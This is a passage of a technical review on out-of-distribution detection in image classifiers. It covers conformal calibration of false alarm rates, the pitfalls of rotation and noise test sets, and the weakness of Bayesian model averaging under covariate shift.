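| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target for all three models, but GPT-4o's detection rate fell so far that Bista and colleagues would not use it at this level. They attribute the larger gaps to coarse scores. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps. When they ran the model with some randomness and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 for a single run to 105, and the conformal detection rate rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. False alarms stayed at about 0.5%.

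Ties probably also explain much of the conformal thresholds' advantage. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for sampling error alone to turn a rate of 1% into Claude's 4.0%. It seems more likely that the ordinary threshold fell on a large block of equal scores and flagged the whole block, while the conformal rule left it unflagged. If so, an ordinary quantile that treated ties as cautiously would have done about as well. The two methods gave similar results with BERT, whose scores had few ties.

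An averaged softmax probability can take many values, so coarse scores are less of a concern for most image classifiers. They would matter for a detector that runs ten dropout passes and counts how many disagree with the most common answer, because that count can take at most ten values.

*ConformalGuard* also tested smaller held-out sets with BERT. The false alarm rate averaged 0.6% at every size from 100 to 2,000 emails, but its standard deviation across random choices of the held-out set fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples.

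Class-wise p-values need even more data because each class has its own held-out set. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, computed a p-value for each class and used the largest. Their best version reached an AUROC of 98.9% on coloured handwritten digits, with about 600 held-out pictures per class. Two of three versions scored exactly 50%, no better than guessing, at detecting unfamiliar breeds in photographs of dogs. But detectors without p-values did well on that task.

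They suggest that the held-out sets were too small. The dog dataset had only 1,394 training pictures for ten breeds, and if they held out a tenth of them, as the digit figures imply, each breed had about 14 held-out pictures. The smallest possible p-value would then be about 0.07, so the detector could never flag anything at the 5% level. But this doesn't explain the third version, whose AUROC was 2.4%. Coarse p-values push the AUROC towards 50%, while one this low means that the detector ranked nearly all the pictures backwards. An error in the direction of the score seems more likely.

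*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) applies the same conformal threshold formula at a larger scale to detect artificially generated chest X-rays, with 3,000 genuine X-rays as the held-out set and a target of 5%.

### How far one held-out set can be trusted

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets that the designer might have drawn. A designer normally draws one and keeps using it, and its actual false alarm rate may be higher or lower. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the distribution of that rate when there are no ties:

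Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

For n = 999 and α = 5%, this is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The actual rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%, and it will exceed 5% for nearly half of all held-out sets. With n = 99, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points.

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They divided more than 530,000 images into 53 held-out sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

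A designer who wants more assurance that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen level can set a higher threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes one way to do this, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks a held-out score high enough to keep the rate below that level with high probability. With 999 held-out scores, the threshold must be the 39th largest score instead of the 50th to give 95% confidence that the actual false alarm rate is at most 5%. The average false alarm rate then falls to 3.9%, but the detector misses more shifted pictures.

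The fire detector controls the opposite error, the share of fires it misses. The same approach would work for rotated pictures, but the designer would need a representative sample of them, and the threshold might not suit other angles or kinds of shift.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee weakens if ordinary inputs change after calibration. For a camera system, a new lamp could be enough. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the false alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. In general, the rate can be as high as α + ε, where ε is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software package, nonconform, can give more weight to the held-out inputs that most resemble the new conditions, but this works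 only if the held-out set contains some inputs like the new ones.

Even without such a change, the guarantee may not hold within a subgroup. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies class-wise p-values to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events. At the 5% threshold, the false alarm rate among spectra with high anomaly scores was closer to 25%. In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) calibrated five detectors at the 5% level on census data, and they flagged between 4.4% and 7.9% of a set of real test records. The records were not a random sample, since all had a favourable outcome such as a high income, and this may explain why four of the five rates were above 5%.

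Combining detectors can also change the false alarm rate. Ali notes that calibrating each detector separately does not guarantee a joint false alarm rate. If a system flags a picture whenever any of three detectors does, and each has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

When shifted inputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are rotated, and the detector catches 80 of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also flags 495 upright pictures, so 86% of its flags are wrong. If the threshold were the mean and the scores of upright pictures were exponentially distributed, it would flag about 3,640 upright pictures.

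Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs and a target rate α. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. In an example using space shuttle data, with a target of 20% and 1,000 held-out records, the detector found 99% of the anomalies and 18% of its flags were wrong. Large batches require large held-out sets, however. With 999 held-out scores, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in a batch of 10,000 pictures with a 5% target, the procedure flags either none of them or at least 200.

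Sometimes the shift affects every picture after a certain moment, as when someone knocks a camera out of position. The nonconform package can then combine evidence from successive pictures. One version keeps a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new picture, so small p-values increase it and large ones reduce it. Three pictures in a row with p = 0.01 would raise it from 1 to 125. For ordinary pictures, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, provided that each p-value is valid given the earlier ones. P-values computed from a single reused held-out set may not meet this condition.

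Conformal calibration also does not guarantee any particular detection rate. A detector that gave every picture a random score would meet the 5% guarantee but catch only 5% of the rotated pictures.

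## Rotation as a graded shift

A detector's false alarm rate depends only on upright pictures, but its detection rate also depends on how the experimenter rotated the others. Test sets called "rotated MNIST" can differ a lot. *Polar Transformer Networks* (2017) lists one version with rotations of any angle, another with rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, and a third with rotations of up to 45 degrees either way plus rescaling and shifts. A fixed schedule, such as Ahmed and colleagues' twelve steps of 7 degrees, gives a separate result for each angle, while random angles combine mild and drastic rotations into one number.

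### How software turns a picture

To rotate a picture by an angle θ, software usually works backwards from the new picture. With positions measured from the centre, the new pixel at (u, v) takes its value from this point in the original:

(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ)

This point usually falls between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. A point a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (255) gets a value of about 64, so sharp edges turn grey. Spline interpolation uses more neighbours and keeps edges sharper, but it can make pixels beside them slightly too dark or too bright.

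Bilinear interpolation also smooths out fine grain. If neighbouring pixels carry independent noise and the sampling points are evenly spread between them, the noise variance falls to 4/9 of its original value on average. The reduction is about the same at 7 degrees as at 45, but there is none at 90 degrees because every sampling point lands exactly on a pixel. The score of a detector that responds to blur would therefore jump at the first step of a rotation schedule and then level off. The smoothing can also change the input likelihood p(x).

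The corners are a second problem. If a square picture keeps its size, some points near the corners of the new picture lie outside the original, and an equal area of the original falls outside the new frame. For angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the empty share is

1 − 2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

The software can fill this area with a constant, usually black, or crop it away. Cropping to the largest upright square that fits inside the rotated picture and resizing it to the original size enlarges the contents by a factor of sin θ + cos θ.

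| Angle | Empty area without cropping | Enlargement with cropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 1.00 |
| 7° | 5.4% | 1.11 |
| 15° | 10.1% | 1.22 |
| 30° | 15.5% | 1.37 |
| 45° | 17.2% | 1.41 |
| 60° | 15.5% | 1.37 |
| 90° | 0% | 1.00 |

Cropping and black filling both peak at 45 degrees and vanish at 90. Black filling does little harm on MNIST, because the background is already black and the digits sit well inside the frame. Clothes in Fashion-MNIST often reach the edge of the frame, so rotation can cut off the ends of a pullover's sleeves. Rotated colour photographs have a black triangle in each corner, which a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has probably never seen.

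A paper should therefore state its full rotation procedure. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) does so for its rotated digits, specifying bilinear interpolation, no enlargement of the canvas, and a fill value of 0. *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) instead uses nearest-neighbour interpolation and first adds a border of zeros so that rotation doesn't cut off any of the picture.

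### Telling the rotation from its traces

If the NLL rises on rotated photographs, the cause could be the unusual orientation, the blur, the black triangles or the enlargement. A few extra test pictures can help separate these causes. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees and then back leaves it upright but interpolated twice, which tests the effect of the blur. Pasting black triangles onto upright pictures tests the effect of the corners. Quarter turns avoid both the blur and the triangles. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) produces quarter turns by flipping and transposing the pixel grid, which leaves no easily detectable low-level traces.

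An experimenter can also crop every picture, including the upright ones, by the amount needed at 45 degrees, so that the enlargement no longer depends on the angle. Keeping only a central circle of each picture has a similar effect. *Polar Transformer Networks* cropped its rotated house numbers from larger photographs, so real background filled the corners.

JPEG compression can leave a less visible trace, a faint grid, because it processes a picture in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The grid rotates with the picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate the angle of rotated photographs and cropped away the empty corners. Several networks learned to estimate the angle from the grid.

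Woehrer showed this by giving one of the networks rotated noise textures, which have no upright direction. The JPEG grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so it reveals the angle only up to a multiple of 90 degrees. Guessing would come within 5 degrees of the correct angle, up to such a multiple, 11.1% of the time. The network did so for 12.9% of textures without a grid and for 96.1% of textures that Woehrer had saved as low-quality JPEGs before rotating them. On real photographs, saving the rotated picture again as a JPEG raised the network's average error from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees. To fix this, Woehrer re-saved every training picture after rotation, which puts a new, upright grid on top of the old one.

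These networks were trained on tens of thousands of rotated photographs to predict rotation angles. A classifier trained only on upright pictures gains nothing from using the grid, so I expect blur and black corners to affect its NLL more.

 A detector tuned on rotated photographs could still pick up the grid.

### Rotated pictures in the training data

Many training recipes include rotation augmentation, which adds randomly rotated copies of the training images with the same labels. If those rotations include 60 degrees, a boot rotated by 60 degrees is no longer OOD. A well-trained network should give it a low NLL, and it is correct for a detector not to flag it.

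Augmentation removes the shift only for the angles it covers. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) trained networks on digits rotated by about 90 or 270 degrees and tested them on upright and upside-down digits. With ordinary training, the network classified 0 fairly well but did poorly on every other digit.

A network can have a flat curve of NLL against angle without having learned to handle rotation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) measured how much networks' outputs changed when the input was turned in steps of 45 degrees, and found that networks with random weights were sometimes more stable than trained ones. An untrained ten-class network that always gives nearly equal probabilities would have an NLL of about 2.30 at every angle, so the height of the curve matters as well as its slope.

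### Why a larger angle is not always a larger shift

A 1 turned by 90 degrees becomes a horizontal bar, but at 180 degrees it looks like a 1 again. The digits 0 and 8 also look almost the same after a 180-degree turn. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) trained a model to estimate the rotation of digits, and some of its estimates for 0, 1 and 8 were wrong by about 180 degrees. These three digits make up 31% of the MNIST test set, so a 180-degree rotation, which seems like the most severe shift, barely changes nearly a third of the images.

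The effect of rotation varies by digit. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), one network's entropy for a 3 stayed low within 30 degrees of upright and rose beyond that. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) rotated digits through 360 degrees. Uncertainty stayed low for a 0 but was high for an upside-down 4, even when the network classified the 4 correctly. An average over all ten digits hides these differences, so it helps to plot the NLL for each class separately.

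Rotation can make the labels of 6 and 9 doubtful. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, but the experimenter still labels it 6. As Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) note in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) stays the same, but an image like this would have been labelled 9 in the training data.

Suppose a classifier gives this picture a probability of 0.99 for 9 and 0.005 for 6. The NLL is 5.30 if the label is 6, which counts as a successful detection, and 0.01 if the label is 9. The largest-probability score is 0.01 in both cases, so a detector without labels would accept the picture, and most people would also read it as a 9. Sixes and nines make up 20% of the MNIST test set. If the classifier mistook every 6 for a 9 and every 9 for a 6 at 180 degrees, these digits would add 20 percentage points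 to the labelled detection rate at any threshold below 0.693.

Networks do not always confuse 6 and 9 completely. In the 2021 experiment on upside-down digits, consistency between the two orientations fell by only 2–3% for these digits, and *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* suggests that the network may use features that people find hard to see. But when *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) grouped digits by rotation-invariant features, accuracy was low for both 6 and 9, and removing the nines raised overall accuracy significantly. Kvinge and colleagues used only the digits 0 to 8 in their rotation tests, which avoids the problem.

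### The 2019 benchmark on rotated digits

Much of the current practice follows *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison by researchers at Google. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and variational inference, along with versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. For the digit experiment, they rotated MNIST images with spline interpolation, in steps of 15 degrees up to 180, and averaged 300 predictions for each random method.

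Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods, but their Brier scores differed. Variational inference was the least accurate on upright digits, yet it had by far the best Brier score under large shifts because it was less often confidently wrong. Temperature scaling, which the researchers fitted on ordinary validation data, did worse under shift than nearly every method except the unmodified network.

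A Brier curve can look different from an NLL curve. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class, lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the NLL from 4.61 to 9.21, but the Brier score, averaged over ten classes, rises only from 0.196 to 0.200. The benchmark paper notes that NLL can overweight such small probabilities.

They also tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers on 16 kinds of image corruption, including blur, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, the median NLL over these 80 conditions was 1.12 for the ordinary network, 0.87 with temperature scaling, 0.77 with dropout and 0.65 for the ensemble. In the worst quarter of conditions, the ordinary network's NLL was about 2.36 or higher, which is worse than the NLL from giving all ten classes equal probability.

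In a 2020 summary of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, two of its authors concluded that the models were "becoming confidently wrong" as the shift increased, rather than less sure. Confident mistakes raise only the score that uses labels, so a steep NLL curve does not show that the same network can detect rotation without labels.

The ranking of methods on MNIST also failed to carry over to other tasks. Variational inference did best on rotated digits, but ensembles did best on most other tasks, and variational inference was hard to get working on larger datasets. Rotated digits are still a common test. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) plots NLL against rotation angle for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The paper's method adds uncertainty to a trained network without changing the predicted classes, so any difference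 in NLL from the original network comes from the probabilities, not accuracy.

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) reused the 2019 predictions to study prediction sets. A 95% prediction set is the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. If the top three probabilities are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.03, the set contains three classes. Computing the set's size requires no label, so the size could serve as a detection score.

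At 15 degrees, the sets of all seven methods still contained the true digit at least 95% of the time, and most had barely grown. Coverage then fell as the angle increased, but beyond about 120 degrees it rose again and the sets became smaller. Kompa and colleagues attribute this to digits such as 0 and 8 that look the same upside down. Sixes and nines may also contribute to the smaller sets, though they would lower coverage. Some rotations of 180 degrees would therefore be harder to detect from set size than rotations of 120 degrees.

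### Rejecting rotated pictures by their variance

In *A Low-Power Bayesian Head Using SOT-MRAM Arrays*, Quintino Palhares, Miquel and colleagues (2026) used rotation to test a label-free filter for low-power chips. In simulations, they ran each picture through a network 25 times, adding small random changes to the network's internal sums, and measured how much the predictions varied. The filter rejected any picture whose prediction variance was above the third quartile for the training data.

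As the angle increased, the variance rose and accuracy fell. On MNIST, accuracy dropped from 0.96 to 0.18, and on CIFAR-10 it dropped from 0.90 to 0.35. Accuracy on the pictures the filter accepted was higher than on all pictures by an average of 34.29% for CIFAR-10 and 9.61% for MNIST. The wording suggests these are relative gains. If so, an average gain would raise the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0.35 to only 0.47. The filter helped less on MNIST, where accuracy fell further, perhaps because a rotated digit can look like a different one.

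The filter also rejects some upright pictures that the network would have classified correctly. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.98 with the filter. If the filter rejected a quarter of the upright pictures, as a third-quartile threshold implies, the network would have classified about 66% of the rejected ones correctly.

Quintino Palhares and colleagues also used rotated images to choose their distribution of random changes. They tried several and kept the one whose accuracy and variance behaved most consistently. Reporting results on the same kind of shift probably makes the filter look better than it would on an unfamiliar one. Choosing the distribution on blurred images and testing it on rotated ones would have been a stronger test.

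### A normal range of angles for each class

These experiments count every rotated picture as shifted, even a digit that leans no further than ordinary handwriting. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) instead counts an angle as OOD only if it is unusual for that kind of object in the training data. In its MNIST experiment, the digits 0 to 4 appeared at angles up to 60 degrees either way and the digits 5 to 9 at up to 90, so a 75-degree rotation is OOD for a 3 but not for a 7.

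RECON learns these ranges without class labels. It starts from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, which separates an object's shape from its angle. The autoencoder measures angles from an arbitrary starting position, so a 7 at "zero degrees" may be upside down. To correct this, RECON finds the training pictures with the most similar shapes, ten in the main experiments, and takes the centre of their angles as the new zero. Other networks then learn to predict this correction and the normal range of angles for a new picture. The detection score is

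s(x) = −ln p(angle of x | normal range for its shape)

This score is also a negative log-likelihood, but of the angle instead of the class, so it can be computed without the true label. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Urbano and colleagues drew the angles from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 32 degrees for coats and 64 degrees for ankle boots. With exact estimates and angles in degrees, a coat turned by 64 degrees would score 6.38 and a boot turned by the same amount would score 5.58. The coat's rotation is more unusual because it is two standard deviations from upright, while the boot's is one.

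RECON can distinguish upright 6s from upright 9s, whereas the autoencoder it builds on maps both to the same image. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees would presumably still pass as an upright 9.

Since RECON estimates the angle, a system can also turn the picture upright and classify it instead of flagging it. This correction raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on upright pictures from 65.1% to 91.0% on the rotated digits and from 57.1% to 82.0% on the rotated clothes. The method assumes that the whole picture is rotated by the same angle, so Urbano and colleagues expect difficulties with natural scenes, where a car may be rotated while the street around it is not.

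## Added noise as a graded shift

Papers on OOD detection use the word "noise" for two different tests. In one, the experimenter adds random values to the pixels of a real picture, and in the other, every pixel is random. A noisy picture keeps its correct label, but pure noise has no correct class, so its labelled NLL is undefined.

A detector that catches pure noise can still miss noisy pictures, because the two have very different statistics. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Suppose their correlation is 0.95, and the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the correlation only to

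0.95 × 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.1²) = 0.82

The correlation is 0 in pure noise, so detecting pure noise is weak evidence that a detector will also detect a drop in correlation from 0.95 to 0.82.

### The noise recipe

"Uniform noise with amplitude 0.5" can describe two different shifts. Noise drawn uniformly from [0, a] brightens the image by a/2 on average and has a standard deviation of a/√12. Noise drawn uniformly from [−a, a] leaves the average brightness unchanged and has a standard deviation of a/√3. For a = 0.5, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.29, so the symmetric version is twice as grainy.

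Clipping complicates this. Noise can push pixels below 0 or above 1, and software often resets them to the nearest limit. With a = 0.5, the results depend on the original pixel:

| Original pixel | U(0, 0.5): mean | U(0, 0.5): standard deviation | U(−0.5, 0.5): mean | U(−0.5, 0.5): standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
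| White (1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Clipping makes even symmetric noise brighten a black background, which matters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. An experimenter can check how much of a rise in NLL comes from brightness by adding a constant 0.25 to clean images and scoring those too.

The noise amplitude also means little without the pixel scale. Image files usually store values from 0 to 255, and noise of 0.5 on that scale is invisible. Most networks also receive inputs that the software has normalised by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, noise of 0.1 added before normalisation is four times as strong as the same noise added afterwards, because the division turns 0.1 into 0.4. Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 would be a worse mistake, because it would turn every pixel darker than average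 into an average one.

A full description might read: "We added uniform noise from −0.2 to 0.2, drawn independently for each pixel and colour channel, to images on the 0-to-1 scale, then clipped the result to that scale before normalising."

### Detection rates for both kinds of noise

*Spatial-SpinDrop* and *Scale-Dropout*, the two 2023 papers on dropout for low-power chips, tested both kinds of noise. For each class, their label-free rule takes the 10th percentile of the probabilities from the T passes, and it flags the picture if the largest of these percentiles is below a threshold. *Spatial-SpinDrop* set the threshold at 0.9 and *Scale-Dropout* at 0.95. (The formula in *Spatial-SpinDrop* averages the passes before taking the percentile, which would leave only one value per class. The later paper's version takes it over the separate passes.)

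The percentile makes the rule stricter than a threshold on the average. Suppose 17 of 20 passes give "ship" a probability of 0.99 and the other three give it 0.40. The average is just above 0.90, but the 10th percentile is 0.40, so the detector flags the picture.

Both papers trained their networks on CIFAR-10 and used the same six test sets of 8,000 images each. Two contained pure noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 or from U(0, 1). Two contained CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian or uniform noise. The other two were the SVHN house numbers and STL10, a collection of photographs from ImageNet. These are the detection rates for the four noise sets, with the share of clean images flagged:

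| Method and network | Pure Gaussian | Pure uniform | CIFAR-10 + Gaussian | CIFAR-10 + uniform | Clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial dropout, ResNet-18 | 99.56% | 99.94% | 96.1% | 81.68% | not reported |
| Same, dropout in last two convolutional layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.26% | not reported |
| Spatial dropout, VGG | 99.99% | 100% | 92.9% | 78.91% | not reported |
| Spatial dropout, ResNet-20 | 97.2% | 100% | 90.79% | 87.94% | not reported |
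| Scale dropout, ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 97.49% | 77.77% | 22.52% |
| Scale dropout, VGG | 95.36% | 95.40% | 96.19% | 88.73% | 22.57% |
| Scale dropout, ResNet-20 | 96.51% | 100% | 90.34% | 93.55% | 58.98% |

With the first network, the detector caught nearly all the pure uniform noise but missed 18% of the CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise. The scale-dropout VGG network did slightly better on images with Gaussian noise than on pure Gaussian noise, so pure noise is not always easier to detect.

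Neither paper gives the amplitude of the noise added to CIFAR-10. The 81.68% could therefore be for barely visible grain or heavy static, and nobody can repeat the test exactly. *Spatial-SpinDrop* also reports detection rates without false alarm rates. This omission could matter, because the scale-dropout detector flagged more than a fifth of clean images with two networks and 59% with the third (last column), although the paper's other figures for the third network imply about 48%. A threshold of 0.9 should flag fewer clean images than one of 0.95, but the two papers use different networks, so the scale-dropout rates may not apply to *Spatial-SpinDrop*.

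The lowest rate in *Spatial-SpinDrop* was 64.39%. The paper's text attributes it to CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, but the results table lists it under STL10. The table is probably right, since it gives a separate rate of 81.68% for the noisy images. STL10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so it too is mostly a test of covariate shift.

*Scale-Dropout* also includes a graded test on a single picture of a ship. As the uniform noise increased, the predictions from 100 passes spread further apart. From the fifth of the twelve versions onward, the network classified the ship as a truck or a bird, but the spread was also very large. This is how a label-free detector should behave, though a test on one image is weak evidence.

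### CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, avoids many of these problems because everyone downloads the same altered images. It applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five intensities. The 2019 comparison of Bayesian methods described earlier also used such images. Papers variously include 15, 16, 18 or 19 corruptions, so their averages are not strictly comparable.

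*Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging* (2024) reports accuracy and NLL at each intensity. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the averages were:

| Intensity | Accuracy | Mean NLL | Mean NLL ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.62% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 76.47% | 0.73 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 74.10% | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 70.42% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 64.41% | 1.08 | 3.0 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is almost constant, so for this network the mean NLL adds very little information about the severity of the corruption beyond what the accuracy provides.

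Preprocessing can have a larger effect than the choice of detector. *Scale-Dropout* first reports average detection rates on CIFAR-10-C of 87.06% for VGG, 86.10% for ResNet-18 and 97.64% for ResNet-20. Normalising each colour channel to match the clean training data lowered these rates to 58.48%, 56.21% and 87.73%. It also lowered VGG's average corruption error from 82.84% to 49.95%.

If 82.84% is an ordinary error rate, the network did little better than guessing, which would give 90%. The unprocessed images may have skipped the normalisation that the network expected. In that case, the detector was partly reacting to the wrong pixel scale, and the lower rates are the better guide. Those rates were 58% for VGG and 88% for ResNet-20, compared with false alarm rates of 23% and 59%. VGG's lowest rate for any corruption was 29.53%, for brightness, which is only 7 percentage points above its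 false alarm rate. But brightness reduced VGG's accuracy by just 6.89%, so there was less reason to flag those images.

A score can detect noise without identifying which answers the noise has made wrong. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) built ensembles whose members share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers. It measured the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members gave the same class. On clean CIFAR-100 images, this difference was low for correct answers and high for wrong ones. On noisy and rotated images it rose overall, so an operator could use it to notice a failing camera. But its distribution was similar for correct and wrong answers, so the operator could not use it to decide which pictures to trust.

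### When a better Bayesian network is less robust

Dropout and variational inference only approximate the Bayesian average over weight settings, so one might expect a more accurate average to cope better with noise. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a ball rolling through the space of weight settings and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its plausibility. On CIFAR-10, HMC needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, which is far too much for routine use.

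On clean CIFAR-10 images, the resulting network had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than both a single trained network and an ensemble of 50. On corrupted images it was the worst of the methods tested, and at high intensities it did worse than even the single network.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this. Their most striking example is pixelation, which turns a picture into coarse blocks. At the strongest setting, the HMC network was 44% accurate and the single network 69%, although the HMC network had been about 5 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

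Smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90%. The Bayesian networks also had serious problems with noise. They were most competitive on digits that were rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted, so good results on rotation may not carry over to noise.

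### How noise gets through the unused weights

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, with a value of 0. Each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A corner pixel contributes 0 whatever its weight is, so the training data contain no information about that weight.

A Bayesian network begins with a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and training updates it. The corner pixels are zero in every training picture, so training leaves the distribution of their weights unchanged. Every sampled network therefore has random corner weights. These weights have no effect while the corner pixels are zero, but when noise makes the pixels non-zero, each neuron receives a random extra input.

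The size of this input depends on how the noise is generated. Suppose a neuron has 100 such pixels, and the prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/100, as Izmailov and colleagues used on MNIST. The variance of the extra input is then the average squared pixel value. For noise from U(0, a), or from U(−a, a) without clipping, this is a²/3, so the standard deviation is 0.29 when a = 0.5. Clipping the symmetric noise at 0 halves the variance and lowers the standard deviation to 0.20.

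Ordinary training avoids the problem because it looks for a single best setting of the weights and penalises large weights. The penalty pushes unused weights to 0, so noise in the corners has no effect. Izmailov and colleagues call the resulting setting the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

Averaging many sampled networks does not cancel the effects of the random inputs, even though the inputs have mean 0. Later layers transform them nonlinearly, so positive and negative inputs don't have equal and opposite effects on the class probabilities. In a model that is linear in its weights, the effects would cancel, and the average prediction would match the MAP solution.

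The same problem arises without any black pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training picture. Their contribution to a neuron can be written as

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(w₁ + w₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)(w₁ − w₂)/2

The last term is always 0 in training, so the data don't constrain w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior distribution. Independent noise makes the two pixels differ, so the random value of w₁ − w₂ then affects the output. Izmailov and colleagues prove a general version for any linear relation that holds across all the training inputs. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the picture, the relation must hold within every patch the filter covers.

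Their experiments support the explanation. In directions along which the training digits barely vary, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were near 0. When they added noise only along the 50 directions of least variation, the Bayesian network lost accuracy and the MAP network hardly did. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. Very small training sets also leave many directions unused, and with only 50 training digits the Bayesian network reached 53.4% accuracy, while the MAP network reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, the two networks were equally accurate.

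Methods that need less compute largely avoid this weakness. An ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions, and dropout modifies the training of one, so their unused weights also shrink towards 0. The low-power dropout detectors should therefore not have this weakness. Variational inference is also fairly robust in practice.

### What this does to the scores

In a labelled test, a network that copes worse with a shift can appear better at detecting it. Under the strongest pixelation, the HMC network misclassifies 56% of the pictures and the MAP network 31%. Any NLL threshold below 0.693 flags all of these mistakes, so the HMC network's guaranteed detection rate is 25 percentage points higher.

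The mean NLL does not track this accuracy gap closely. For the small CIFAR-10 networks, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC had a better log-likelihood than MAP on average across the corruptions, but a much worse one than the ensemble under strong corruption. Averaging predictions over the HMC samples probably makes many of the extra mistakes less confident, which limits their NLL.

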